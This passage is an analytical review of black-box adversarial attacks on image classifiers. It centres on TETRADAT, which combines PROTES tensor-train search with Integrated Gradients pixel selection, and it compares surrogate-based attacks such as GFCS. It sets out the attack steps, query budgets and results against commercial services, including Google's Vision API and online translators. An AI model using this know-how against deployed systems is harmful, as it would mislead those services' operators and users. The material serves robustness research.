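The derivation also requires p to be a probability, which is a train entry divided by the sum of all entries. The formula in the PROTES paper takes the logarithm of the entry without this division. In the two-pixel example, a plain gradient step on that formula would multiply all the cores by the same factor and leave the distribution unchanged. The omission may only be notational, but an implementation should divide by the sum.

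### Computing cost

For M queries, Batsheva and colleagues put the amount of computation on the order of

> M × d × ((k/K) × s × R² + (N + R) × R + α(N))

where s is the number of gradient steps per round and α(N) is the work of one random draw among N options. The first term is the cost of the updates, and the other two are the cost of sampling. With the standard settings and two options per variable, the updates contribute 2.5 and the sampling 35 plus the draw. PROTES therefore spends most of its time producing candidates. The total grows in proportion to the number of variables and doesn't include the time the target model needs to answer.

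On problems with 50 binary variables, PROTES took between two and three seconds to make 10,000 queries on a laptop. TTOpt took at most 0.13 seconds, and a portfolio of classical methods took more than a minute.

### Estimation-of-distribution algorithms

PROTES belongs to an older family of methods called estimation-of-distribution algorithms (Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres, 2024, *Tensor Network Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*). These algorithms select good candidates, fit or update a probability model to match them, and sample new candidates from the model. They resemble genetic algorithms, but with a probability model in place of crossover. The simplest versions treat all variables as independent, as a rank-1 tensor train does.

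PROTES has been compared with GEO (generator-enhanced optimisation), another tensor-train method. PROTES adjusts its existing train using only the best candidates from the latest round. GEO stores every candidate it has evaluated and in each round trains a model on a sample of them, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. GEO's train contains positive and negative numbers, and the squares of its entries give the probabilities.

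One might expect a model that describes the good candidates more accurately to find better ones. Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres tested this with GEO on a financial problem: choose 20 to 30 of 107 stocks so that an equally weighted portfolio fluctuates as little as possible. They made the model worse in three ways, and each of them could improve the search:

- They flipped each bit of every sample with a small probability. A rate of about 1% worked best over 40 runs, and without any flips the typical run missed the optimum.
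- They added random noise to the numbers in the cores, and a moderate amount helped.
- They lowered the rank. Results tended to get worse as the rank increased from 2 to 20.

In all three cases they confirmed that the weaker model matched the distribution of its training examples less closely, so overfitting can't explain the result. Their explanation is that a model that reproduces known candidates too faithfully stops exploring. They recommend randomly mutating the samples so that the user can control exploration separately.

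They then ran several solvers on two knapsack problems and two logic problems, with up to 250 binary variables and 60,000 queries. The two best solvers were a rank-2 train and an equally simple model in which each variable depends only on the one before it, each combined with mutation. Both found the optimum in all 50 runs on each knapsack problem and in 47 of 50 runs on the smaller logic problem. The next best solver found it in 37. The paper labels that solver as GEO but gives it the PROTES sample sizes, so it could be either.

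These results weaken the case for high ranks but don't establish what rank an attack needs. The experiments on rank used GEO, which retrains its model from scratch in each round, whereas PROTES changes its tensor train gradually, so it keeps some of its initial randomness. Batsheva and colleagues found PROTES fairly stable at ranks 3, 5 and 7. The final comparison also didn't include a model with fully independent variables, so it can't show how much modelling any dependence between variables helps.

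Greater expressiveness may help most when a problem has strict rules. A tensor train can give zero probability to every combination that breaks certain rules, so the search never queries them. Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres see such problems as the most promising use of tensor networks in this family.

### The PROTES benchmarks

Batsheva and colleagues compared PROTES with seven other methods on 20 problems, with 10,000 queries each. The baselines included TTOpt, Optima-TT, particle swarms and the classical portfolio, which combines CMA-ES, differential evolution and evenly spread sampling. PROTES had the best or joint-best result on 19 problems. In the table, results count as tied if they match to the two digits given in the paper.

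| Problems | Variables | Options per variable | Best alone | Tied for best | Beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 test functions | 7 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 binary problems, such as knapsack | 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 control problems | 25, 50, 100 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 control problems with a constraint | 25, 50, 100 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

PROTES alone got the best result on six problems. On the ten test functions, all three tensor methods got the same results and the classical portfolio matched them on eight, so these functions are too easy to separate the methods.

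The control problems involve choosing when to turn a switch on and off to keep a system close to a target value. PROTES did best on the longest unconstrained version, with a final error measure of 0.030, compared with 0.036 for particle swarms.

In the constrained versions, the switch has to stay on for at least three steps at a time. TTOpt won the 25-step version, with 0.011 against 0.014. All the classical methods failed at 50 and 100 steps, and TTOpt failed at 100. PROTES won both of these longer versions, partly because it started from a train that gave probability only to valid sequences.

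Repeated runs give better evidence than single results. In ten runs on a 50-item knapsack problem with 100,000 queries, PROTES averaged −3,095, where lower is better and the optimum is −3,103. The portfolio averaged −3,075, Optima-TT −3,048 and TTOpt −2,992. PROTES and the portfolio each found the optimum at least once.

None of the 20 problems is an attack on a neural network. The first such attack from this line of work targeted text. In *Translate your gibberish*, Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023) used a gradient-free tensor-based optimiser to attack the online translators of Google, DeepL and Yandex, translating between Russian and English. They found nonsensical inputs that produced wrong or offensive translations, and harmless-looking phrases that the services refused to translate. Text suits this kind of optimiser because it is already discrete. Each position in a sentence can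 be a variable whose options are a list of possible words.

### More than a thousand variables

The largest PROTES benchmark has 100 variables. Batsheva and colleagues report, but do not describe, "numerous technical difficulties" at 1,000 variables and above. TETRADAT later used PROTES with 5,000 variables, so the difficulties didn't rule out larger problems, but the benchmarks don't show how well PROTES searches at that size.

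As remedies, they suggest replacing general-purpose automatic differentiation with methods designed for tensor trains, and using the hierarchical Tucker format, which arranges the cores in a tree instead of a chain. A chain of 5,000 variables takes 5,000 multiplications in sequence, while a balanced tree has only 13 levels, and a computer can process all the cores on a level at the same time.

No one seems to have published a hierarchical Tucker version of PROTES. It would probably be faster, but dependence between neighbouring pixels would still be hard to store, because the top of a balanced tree also splits the image into two halves.

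*Higher-Order vs. Quadratic Binary Optimization* (Salloum, Novoselov et al., 2026) gives practical limits of about 1,000 variables for PROTES, 500 for TTOpt and 100 for Optima-TT. The figures for TTOpt and Optima-TT match the largest tests in the original papers, and the figure for PROTES matches the size at which its designers reported difficulties. All three are therefore better read as a summary of past experience than as fixed limits.

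Experiments show that extra variables can hurt PROTES more than complicated interactions do. Some binary problems contain terms that multiply three or four variables. A standard conversion leaves only products of two, but it adds auxiliary variables, up to seven for each product of four. On a problem with 16 original variables, PROTES found the correct minimum of −1,957 in the original form. After the conversion, it reached only 436 and took eight times as long. It also factored 15, 21, 35 and 77 in the original form but failed on all four after conversion.

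The extra variables in these tests are unusually difficult because each has to agree with several others to avoid a penalty, whereas extra pixels in an image don't have to satisfy such rules. The 16-variable problem also has only 65,536 combinations, few enough to check one by one.

Another recent method refits a tensor train to the objective after each query. Onoue and Kojima (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Discrete Black-Box Optimization Using Tensor Decomposition*, train several such models from different random starts and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. They next query the combination with the largest expected improvement over the best value so far. The training also penalises models that predict low values for combinations known to violate the constraints. PROTES, by contrast, uses such constraints only to set up its initial distribution.

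Onoue and Kojima report that this saves queries on constrained problems, including the design of a pressure vessel. An attack under an L∞ bound would gain little from the penalty, because limiting the options for each pixel already enforces the bound. The penalty would be more useful for limiting the total number of changed pixels, since that constraint depends on all the pixels together. The method is also designed for objectives that take a lot of resources to evaluate, and refitting several models after each of 10,000 queries would take a lot of computation.

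## Choosing pixels from a surrogate model's attribution map

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, far more than the number of variables in any PROTES benchmark. TETRADAT therefore searches only about a tenth of the pixels and chooses them with an attribution map, which measures how much each pixel contributed to a model's score for a class. Computing the map requires gradients, so it has to come from a surrogate model.

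### What one model can reveal about another

A transfer attack works only if raising or lowering particular pixel values has similar effects on the surrogate and the target. With an attribution map, the attacker uses the surrogate only to choose which pixels to change, and still has to learn from the target's scores how to change each one. The map can therefore help even if the same change has opposite effects on the two models.

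Two classifiers that recognise a dog in a photograph probably both rely on the pixels that show the dog. Chertkov and Oseledets therefore claim, without reporting an experiment, that the choice of surrogate model hardly matters as long as the model recognises the object. They suggest that an attacker could even mark the important areas by hand.

Gradients agree less well between models. *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) tested an attack that moves the image only along the gradient of one surrogate, ResNet-152, and checks each step on the target. The attack fooled VGG-16 on 59% of images, ResNet-50 on 76% and Inception v3 on 38%. On the other images, presumably, stepping in either direction along the surrogate's gradient eventually stopped helping.

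There is little evidence that attribution maps agree better across networks. In *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, Huang and Kong (2022) show similar-looking maps of one image from three networks, but they don't measure the similarity.

### From the plain gradient to Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution map is the gradient itself, which Karen Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013:

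> aᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Here f is the surrogate's score for the class, and aᵢ is the attribution of value i. This map fails where the score is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the only input gets an attribution of 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

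For an attacker, the zero gradient can be the right answer, because lowering x from 2 by less than 1 doesn't change the score. Lowering it by 1.5 halves the score, so the gradient is misleading only if the attack allows changes large enough to leave the flat region. The softmax's flatness matters even less for choosing pixels. With two classes, it shrinks every slope by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

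Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image x′ to the actual image x:

> aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The baseline is usually a black image, with all values at 0. In the flat example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

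The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. When the baseline x′ is a black image, its score for the class is normally near zero, so the attributions divide the score of x among its pixels. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning.

Take f = x₁ × x₂ at the point (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). The path is (2t, 3t).

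- The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 3t on the path and averages 1.5. Multiplying by 2 gives 3.
- The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, which is 2t on the path and averages 1. Multiplying by 3 also gives 3.

The two attributions add up to 6, which is f(2, 3) − f(0, 0).

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at m evenly spaced points, so one map takes m gradient calculations on the surrogate and no queries to the target. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, and recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly the total that completeness requires. Their formula evaluates the gradient at the end of each interval. In the product example, 20 points give 3.15 for each input, which is 5% too high, and the 15 points that TETRADAT uses would give 3.2. The error is the same for both inputs here, so it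 doesn't affect their order.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method with axioms because they found no experiment that could separate the faults of a map from those of the model. For example, they prove that among methods that follow a single path, only the one that follows a straight line always gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. The axioms are a good reason to use the method to explain a score, but fair credit may not help an attacker lower that score.

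### Contribution and sensitivity

In the product example, Integrated Gradients assigns both inputs an attribution of 3, but lowering x₁ by 0.1 reduces the product by 0.3, while lowering x₂ by 0.1 reduces it by only 0.2. The plain gradient at that point is (3, 2), which ranks the inputs correctly for a small change.

The gap can be much wider. In a linear model with a black baseline, a pixel's attribution is its weight times its value, but the effect of changing the pixel depends only on the weight. The table shows four grey pixels with values between 0 and 1.

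| Pixel | Value | Weight | Attribution | Largest fall in score from a change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | −4 | −2 | 0.4 |

An attacker who may change two pixels and picks the two with the highest attributions will choose A and B, which can lower the score by 0.4. Changing C and D instead would lower it by 0.9.

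Pixel C is black, so its distance from the baseline is zero and it gets no attribution, whatever its gradient. This matters if its weight is negative, because brightening it is then the most effective change available, but not if its weight is positive, since a black pixel can't be darkened. A baseline of random noise avoids this bias against black pixels, but any pixel that happens to match the noise then gets an attribution near zero.

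Pixel D lowers the score, so it has a negative attribution. TETRADAT sorts pixels by signed value and would put D last, although making it brighter would lower the score further. Real maps also contain such pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues computed attributions for a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs, and found positive values at the edges of the lesions and negative values in the interiors. Sorting by signed value would select the edges and skip the interiors.

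This choice is stranger because TETRADAT can only make a pixel less saturated or brighter, and neither change lowers its red, green or blue value. With a black baseline, a positive attribution means that brightening the pixel raised the score on average along the path. On a linear classifier of grey images, every change TETRADAT could make to pixels with positive attributions would therefore raise the score, and the attack would always fail.

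The attack succeeds on most images in practice, so some part of this account must be wrong for real networks. Large changes to the pixels that show an object may destroy the pattern the network recognises, whichever direction each pixel's value changes in. The baseline could also be part of the explanation, since Chertkov and Oseledets mention both black and noise images without stating which they used.

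### How much the map depends on the model

An attribution map is useful for choosing pixels only if it reflects what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing each new map with the original.

The plain gradient map changed a great deal. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. The ranking of pixels by absolute attribution also stayed similar, but the correlation between signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with Integrated Gradients on an Inception model and also found a rank correlation near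 zero once the last layer was randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training images. The Integrated Gradients maps for these networks still clearly showed the shapes in the images.

The multiplication by xᵢ − x′ᵢ explains much of this. With a black baseline, it makes the image visible in the map even if the gradients are noise. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found a similar weakness in maps that multiply the gradient by the input. On VGG-19, TETRADAT's surrogate network, those maps were much less sensitive to random weights than the paper's modified version.

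TETRADAT's signed ranking looks better than an absolute one in these tests because it changes when the weights do. But the selected pixels can overlap heavily even when the correlation over the whole image is zero. Suppose that randomising the network keeps the size of every attribution but redraws each sign with equal odds. The top tenth of the signed ranking consists of the positive pixels among the largest fifth by size. About half of them would still be positive afterwards, so the selections before and after randomisation would share about 50% of their pixels, compared with 10% for two random selections.

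These results weaken the visual evidence from Huang and Kong, since maps can look alike because they come from the same photograph. They also suggest another reason the choice of surrogate might hardly matter. If the map mostly picks out bright objects, many networks would select similar pixels, even some that have learned little. A map of brightness or edges might then work nearly as well, and an attacker could make one without a surrogate.

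### What a smaller search gains

An attack that leaves out pixels can no longer use their slopes. The linear model roughly describes the trade-off for an attack that estimates gradients from random directions, as NES does. Suppose the selected tenth of the values accounts for a share q of the sum of all squared slopes, and there are far fewer directions than selected values.

Under an L∞ bound, searching only the selected pixels yields √q times the gain of searching the whole image with the same number of queries. Since √q is never more than 1, selecting pixels can't help. The bound lets every pixel change by up to ε regardless of how many others change, so leaving pixels out only gives up changes that were allowed.

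Under an L2 bound, the factor is √(10q), where q is the chosen tenth's share of the squared slopes. A random tenth has q = 0.1, which gives a factor of 1. A tenth with half of the squared slopes gives 2.2 times the gain, because the attack can concentrate a limited total change on the pixels where it has the most effect.

Selecting pixels has a separate benefit for PROTES, which becomes slower and possibly less reliable with more variables. It also limits the number of changed pixels, which matters if the attacker wants to leave most of the image untouched.

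### Saliency maps in other attacks

Huang and Kong use Integrated Gradients in a different way. Their attack, TAIG, is a pure transfer attack that changes every value according to the sign of its attribution:

> x_new = x − α × sign(a)

where α is the step size. With a black baseline, the distance from the baseline is never negative, so the sign of the attribution is the sign of the average gradient. The size of the attribution doesn't matter. Only black values are treated specially, because their attribution is zero and the attack never moves them. TAIG also darkens values with positive attributions and brightens those with negative ones, whereas TETRADAT selects pixels with high positive attributions and then brightens or bleaches them.

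On ResNet-50, 68% of the attribution signs matched those of the plain gradient. A second version, TAIG-R, which averages gradients along a random zigzag path, matched only 58%. Random guessing would match about half. Huang and Kong replaced the plain gradient with each version in three existing transfer attacks. The table gives the average success rate on five other networks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an L∞ bound of 0.05.

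| Transfer attack | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients, straight path | Integrated Gradients, random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILA | 67.0% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| LinBP | 71.6% | 84.4% | 92.4% |
| DI | 42.5% | 66.4% | 85.9% |

The version of TAIG that agrees least with the surrogate's own gradient transfers best. This fits Huang and Kong's explanation that averaging over many altered images removes quirks of the surrogate. Each averaged gradient takes 30 gradient calculations instead of one. The results show that the signs of averaged gradients transfer between networks, but because TAIG changes nearly all values, they don't show whether the pixels with the highest attributions are the best ones to change.

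Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing the ranking in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*. They deleted pixels in order of attribution and recorded how the network's score fell, with a lower result meaning a better map. On ResNet-18, Integrated Gradients scored 11.9 and the plain gradient 15.7. Integrated Gradients also did better on the three other networks. However, deleting a pixel replaces it with a blank value, which is close to the change that Integrated Gradients measures with a black baseline. The test also used the same network for the map and the score. In transfer attacks with a bound of 10/255, Integrated Gradients beat the plain gradient by an average of 8.3 percentage points.

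The paper's main proposal is to make the attribution map from the target model itself, without a surrogate. The method estimates the target's gradient from the target's scores on noisy copies of the image, essentially as NES does. With 10,000 copies, the estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient was only 11.4%, and with 100,000 it was 20.5%.

With 10,000 copies of a 224 × 224 image, exact slopes along random directions would give a similarity of about 25%. The method probably falls short of this because it weights each pattern by the whole score instead of the difference between the scores for opposite patterns, so the constant part of the score adds noise. Restricting the noise to a random rectangle in each copy raised the similarity to as much as 38.5%. Even so, an attacker limited to 10,000 queries could use them all on the map, while a surrogate's map requires none.

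Zhang and colleagues used estimated gradients to attack Google's Vision API, which they treated as a label-only classifier. They converted each label to a number by measuring its distance from the correct label in WordNet, a database that links related words. With up to 10,000 queries per image, the attack fooled the service on 41 of 50 images at a root-mean-square change of 0.1, compared with 32 for the best competing attack. The map in this attack is an estimated gradient that only guides each step, so the result doesn't show that selecting salient pixels helps.

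Lord and colleagues describe two other attacks that do concentrate the search on salient areas. One, by Wang and colleagues (2021), takes its list of pixels from a surrogate's class activation map, which is computed from the network's internal features and shows which regions support a class. The other, an extension of SimBA called SimBA++ by Yang and colleagues (2020), picks pixels at random with probabilities that depend on the size of the surrogate's gradient.

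SimBA++ avoids two of the problems with TETRADAT's selection. It uses the size of the gradient, so the sign of the slope doesn't affect a pixel's chance of being chosen, and black pixels can be chosen too. It also has no cut-off, so pixels that the surrogate scores too low can still be chosen. In the tests by Lord and colleagues, SimBA++ needed a median of 30 queries on VGG-16, 5 on ResNet-50 and 59 on Inception v3. But it also sometimes tries the surrogate's gradient directly, so these low counts are not due to the choice of pixels alone.

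### Surrogate gradients as search directions

If an attacker has a surrogate, its gradient can suggest how to change the pixels as well as which ones to change. Lord and colleagues built an attack called GFCS on this idea. The name stands for "gradient first, coimage second", where the coimage is the set of directions that affect at least one of the surrogate's class scores, to a first approximation. The attack works as follows:

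1. Compute the surrogate's gradient of the margin between the target model's top two classes, at the current image.
2. Try a fixed step along this gradient on the target, then the opposite step if the first doesn't help. Keep a step that improves the target's margin.
3. If neither helps and there are other surrogates, try their gradients in the same way.
4. If all the gradients fail, give every class a random weight, compute the surrogate's gradient of the weighted sum of class scores, and try that direction. Repeat with new weights until a step helps, then return to step 1.

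For Inception v3, the fallback in step 4 still reduces the search from 268,203 dimensions to at most 1,000, one for each class. These dimensions depend on what the surrogate responds to near the current image, so they can change during the attack, whereas TETRADAT's pixel list stays fixed.

Lord and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 images per network, with a limit of 10,000 queries and ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. The table gives median query counts. All four attacks succeeded on at least 98.5% of images on every network.

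| Attack | Use of the surrogate | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | biases random directions towards its gradient | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| SimBA++ | favours pixels with large gradients, sometimes tries the gradient itself | 30 | 5 | 59 |
| SimBA-ODS | uses gradients of random mixtures of class scores | 15 | 11 | 36 |
| GFCS | tries its gradient first, then random mixtures | 6 | 4 | 18 |

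The figures for P-RGF and SimBA-ODS use Lord and colleagues' improved settings. Making SimBA-ODS's step length ten times longer reduced its median query count on VGG-16 from 117 to 15. Part of the difference between published attacks may therefore come from cautious settings.

The perturbation bound was also loose, allowing an L2 norm of about 12.3 on a 224 × 224 image and 16.4 on Inception v3, compared with 5 in the earlier Inception v3 test of Square Attack and SimBA. The low query counts therefore don't show how GFCS would perform under a tighter bound.

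Using four surrogates lowered the median on Inception v3 from 18 to 9. When Lord and colleagues removed the fallback and used only gradients, four surrogates raised the success rate from 59% to 99% on VGG-16, from 76% to 97% on ResNet-50 and from 38% to 80% on Inception v3. One surrogate's gradient often stops being useful, but the attack can usually switch to another's.

The GFCS experiments also tested whether the attack needs gradients from the image it is changing. They ran SimBA with a fixed list of directions, built from gradients on many other images and meant to suit adversarial perturbations in general. SimBA did about as well with this list as with its usual cosine waves, and GFCS needed far fewer queries than either version. The useful information in the surrogate is therefore specific to the current image. An attribution map is also specific to the image, but TETRADAT computes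 it only once and discards the directions.

Chertkov and Oseledets doubt how much a single surrogate can reveal, and they object that training one to imitate a large target takes a lot of computation. GFCS is strong evidence against both points on ordinary ImageNet networks. It used a single off-the-shelf network, not trained to imitate the target, and half of its successful attacks on ResNet-50 took about four queries or fewer.

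Those networks were all trained on the same labelled images, which helps a surrogate's gradients transfer. A pixel list might transfer better to a target with different training data, because it only requires the two models to rely on the same object in the image. Chertkov and Oseledets didn't test that case, since VGG-19 and the networks they attacked were all trained on ImageNet.

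## The complete attack, step by step

Chertkov and Oseledets posted TETRADAT as a preprint on 19 December 2023, and no journal or conference version seems to have followed. For a 224 × 224 image, the attack works as follows:

1. Submit the original image to the target model and note the predicted class c.
2. Compute an Integrated Gradients map for class c on VGG-19, the surrogate model.
3. Keep the 5,000 pixels with the highest attributions, about 10% of the 50,176, and arrange them in order of attribution.
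4. Make a random tensor train of rank 5, with one core for each of these pixels and three options per pixel.
5. Run PROTES to lower the target's score for c. An amplitude ε sets how far each option changes a pixel. Stop when a candidate gets a different label.
6. Store the successful combination of options, halve ε, and return to step 5. Keep the tensor train as it now stands instead of making a new random one.
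7. When the budget of 10,000 queries runs out, build the final image from the last successful combination.

If no candidate changes the label at the first amplitude, the attack fails. If one does, the attack has produced a misclassified image and uses all later queries to make the perturbation smaller. An easy image can therefore take as many queries as a hard one, unless the attacker stops early.

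Steps 2 to 4 need no queries. But if VGG-19 assigns the picture to a class other than c, the map divides up a score that may be close to zero, so the highest-ranked pixels may mean little.

### Three options for each pixel

The options change a pixel's saturation or value, two of the three numbers in the hue-saturation-value (HSV) description of a colour. The value V is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. The saturation S is the difference between the largest and the smallest, divided by the largest. The hue is the position on the colour wheel, and the attack does not change it.

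Take a pixel with red, green and blue at (0.8, 0.4, 0.2). Its value is 0.8 and its saturation is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. With an amplitude of 0.25, the options are:

- **Lower the saturation.** S falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and V stays at 0.8. Every colour number moves a third of the way towards 0.8, which gives about (0.8, 0.53, 0.4).
- **Change nothing.**
- **Raise the value.** V would rise to 1.05, so it stops at the maximum of 1. All three numbers grow by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, which gives (1.0, 0.5, 0.25).

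In general, the first option moves a colour number c to c + (V − c) × ε/S, or to V if ε is larger than S. The third option multiplies c by (V + ε)/V, as long as V + ε is at most 1. Neither formula can lower a colour number or raise it by more than ε, so the attack can't darken a pixel, and the L∞ norm of the perturbation never exceeds the amplitude.

The effect of an option depends heavily on the original colour, as this table shows for an amplitude of 0.25.

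| Pixel | Original | Lower saturation | Raise value |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange-brown | (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.53, 0.4) | (1.0, 0.5, 0.25) |
| dark blue | (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.15, 0.15, 0.2) | (0.23, 0.23, 0.45) |
| pure red | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.25, 0.25) | no effect |
| mid-grey | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | no effect | (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) |
| black | (0, 0, 0) | no effect | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| white | (1, 1, 1) | no effect | no effect |

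A grey pixel has no saturation to reduce, so it has only two distinct options, and a white pixel has only one. The attack could therefore change very little in a photograph of a polar bear in bright sun. Attributions with a black baseline make this worse because they favour bright pixels.

The attack can still create contrast by brightening some pixels and leaving their neighbours unchanged. Adding a fourth option that lowers the value would remove the restriction, but it would enlarge the tensor train by a third, to 499,840 numbers.

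### What 10,000 queries can teach the tensor train

The budget allows 100 rounds of 100 candidates, shared across all the amplitudes. Each round keeps ten candidates, so a whole attack has at most 1,000 selected candidates for fitting the tensor train's 374,880 numbers, or about 375 numbers per candidate.

About a third of these parameters are redundant, because multiplying one core by an invertible matrix and the next core by its inverse leaves every entry of the tensor unchanged. That still leaves about 250 free parameters per selected candidate.

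The budget also limits how much information the attack can get from the target. PROTES uses the target's scores only to choose which ten of each round's hundred candidates to keep. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible choices, so each round provides at most 44 bits, and 100 rounds provide at most 4,400. Specifying one of three options for each of 5,000 pixels takes about 7,900 bits, so the scores can't determine the whole pattern, and the rest is left to chance. The attack can still succeed, because many different patterns may change the label.

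Even the preference for a single pixel is hard to learn. Suppose the score is a sum of 5,000 single-pixel effects of equal size, and each pixel has three options that lower the score, leave it unchanged or raise it. Each option starts with a probability of about a third. Among the best tenth of the candidates, the expected share of the helpful option is only about one percentage point higher. But with ten selected candidates, that share typically varies by about 15 points by chance. If the distribution stayed the same for all 100 rounds, averaging over them would reduce the chance variation to 1.5 points, still more than the signal. Pixels with unusually large effects stand out much sooner, and an attack can still succeed with many weak preferences that are right only slightly more often than wrong.

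A rank-1 train would learn only these single-pixel preferences. It has 5,000 × 3 = 15,000 numbers, 25 times fewer than the rank-5 train. The rank-5 train's extra numbers help only if the search can learn which pixels should change together.

There are about 12.5 million pairs of pixels, and each pair has nine combinations of options. If all options were equally likely, each combination would occur about 111 times among the 1,000 selected candidates, give or take 10. A dependence that shifts this count by a few per cent would be indistinguishable from chance variation, and many pairs would show larger shifts by chance alone.

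The random starting train also limits which dependences the search can learn. By a rough calculation, changing one pixel's option initially shifts the next pixel's probabilities by only about 3% of their size, for example from 33% to 34%, and this influence shrinks by a factor of about seven with every further link. Early updates can therefore build dependence mainly between pixels with similar attributions, which are close together in the train, and not between pixels that touch in the image and might affect the same network filter.

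The strongest argument for the higher rank is that a rank-5 train can hold two quite different whole perturbations that both look promising, whereas a rank-1 train would mostly produce mixtures of the two, which may work worse than either. To keep them separate, though, the train has to carry the choice between them across all 5,000 cores, and the starting train passes almost no information that far. Running the attack at rank 1 with the other settings unchanged would show how much the modelled dependence contributes.

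The settings come from much smaller problems. *High-dimensional Optimization with Low Rank Tensor Sampling and Local Search* (Sozykin, Phan and colleagues, 2025), which Chertkov and Oseledets co-wrote, uses the same batch of 100 and the same ten selected candidates, with rank 5 and 10,000 evaluations, for functions of 100 variables. TETRADAT has fifty times as many variables. The 2025 method also improves each sampled candidate with a local search before updating the tensor train, so the update uses better candidates. Most of the local searches in those experiments need gradients, and a gradient-free one would use up queries.

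### Strong updates and genetic drift

In each round, TETRADAT moves the tensor train further towards the selected candidates than PROTES does with its standard settings. It takes 100 Adam steps with a learning rate of 0.01, instead of one step with a rate of 0.05.

An Adam step usually changes each number in the cores by no more than about the learning rate. One round of standard PROTES therefore changes a number by about 0.05 at most, while one round of TETRADAT can change it by about 1. The numbers start as random values between 0 and 1, so a single round of TETRADAT can overwrite much of that random start.

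Batsheva and colleagues tried such settings, with up to 100 steps and rates from 0.005 to 0.5. On a knapsack problem with 50 variables, PROTES remained stable over a wide range of them. On the Ackley function with seven variables, the settings hardly mattered, except for some poor results at rates of 0.005 and 0.01. These results are weak evidence for how the settings would affect an attack on 5,000 pixels with ten selected candidates per round.

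According to the complexity formula for PROTES, the extra steps also make the updates take more computation than sampling. The updates rise from 2.5 to 250 operations per variable per query, while sampling stays at 40, not counting the random draws. A full attack then takes about 14.5 billion basic operations, nearly seven times as many as with one step per round.

A more serious concern is genetic drift, a term that researchers on estimation-of-distribution algorithms borrow from biology. A probability model fitted to a few selected candidates also picks up features they share by chance. If seven of the ten selected candidates happen to brighten a pixel that has no effect on the score, the model will brighten that pixel more often in the next round, and this bias can grow until the model always brightens it.

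*Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (2019) proves how quickly this happens in simple models that treat binary variables as independent. If the algorithm refits its probabilities to the μ best candidates in every round, the expected number of rounds before a variable with no effect becomes fixed is proportional to μ. For three equally likely options and μ = 10, a standard approximation from population genetics gives about 16 rounds, while TETRADAT may run for 100.

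Drift is slower when an algorithm moves its probabilities only a fraction ρ of the way towards the selected candidates. The paper's drift time grows in proportion to μ/ρ², so moving a tenth of the way instead of the whole way makes it about a hundred times longer. These results don't cover tensor trains, but standard PROTES resembles the partial update, and taking a hundred Adam steps comes closer to a full refit.

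Drift matters more when the useful signals are weak. In the equal-effects example, a typical pixel influences the selection so little that it behaves almost like one with no effect. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to make the population large enough that drift stops being a problem. Beyond that size, the running time grows roughly in proportion to the population size. An attacker can't enlarge the population much, because with 1,000 candidates per round the budget would allow only ten rounds.

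The random mutation that Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres recommend needs no extra queries. At a rate of 1%, it would alter about 50 pixels in each candidate, so no option could disappear for good. That rate worked for their 107 stocks, but it may not suit 5,000 pixels.

### Why the warm start should help

After a success, TETRADAT halves the amplitude ε but keeps the tensor train. In the linear model, halving ε halves the effect of every option, except at pixels that had reached maximum brightness, so the ranking of combinations stays the same. PROTES learns only from this ranking, so what it learned in earlier rounds still applies.

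The linear model also gives a rough estimate of the queries saved. For an attack that averages random directions, the gain was proportional to the amplitude and to the square root of the number of directions, so at half the amplitude the attack needs four times as many queries to lower the score by the same amount. If the first success takes 500 queries, halving the amplitude raises the number to 2,000, and halving it again raises it to 8,000.

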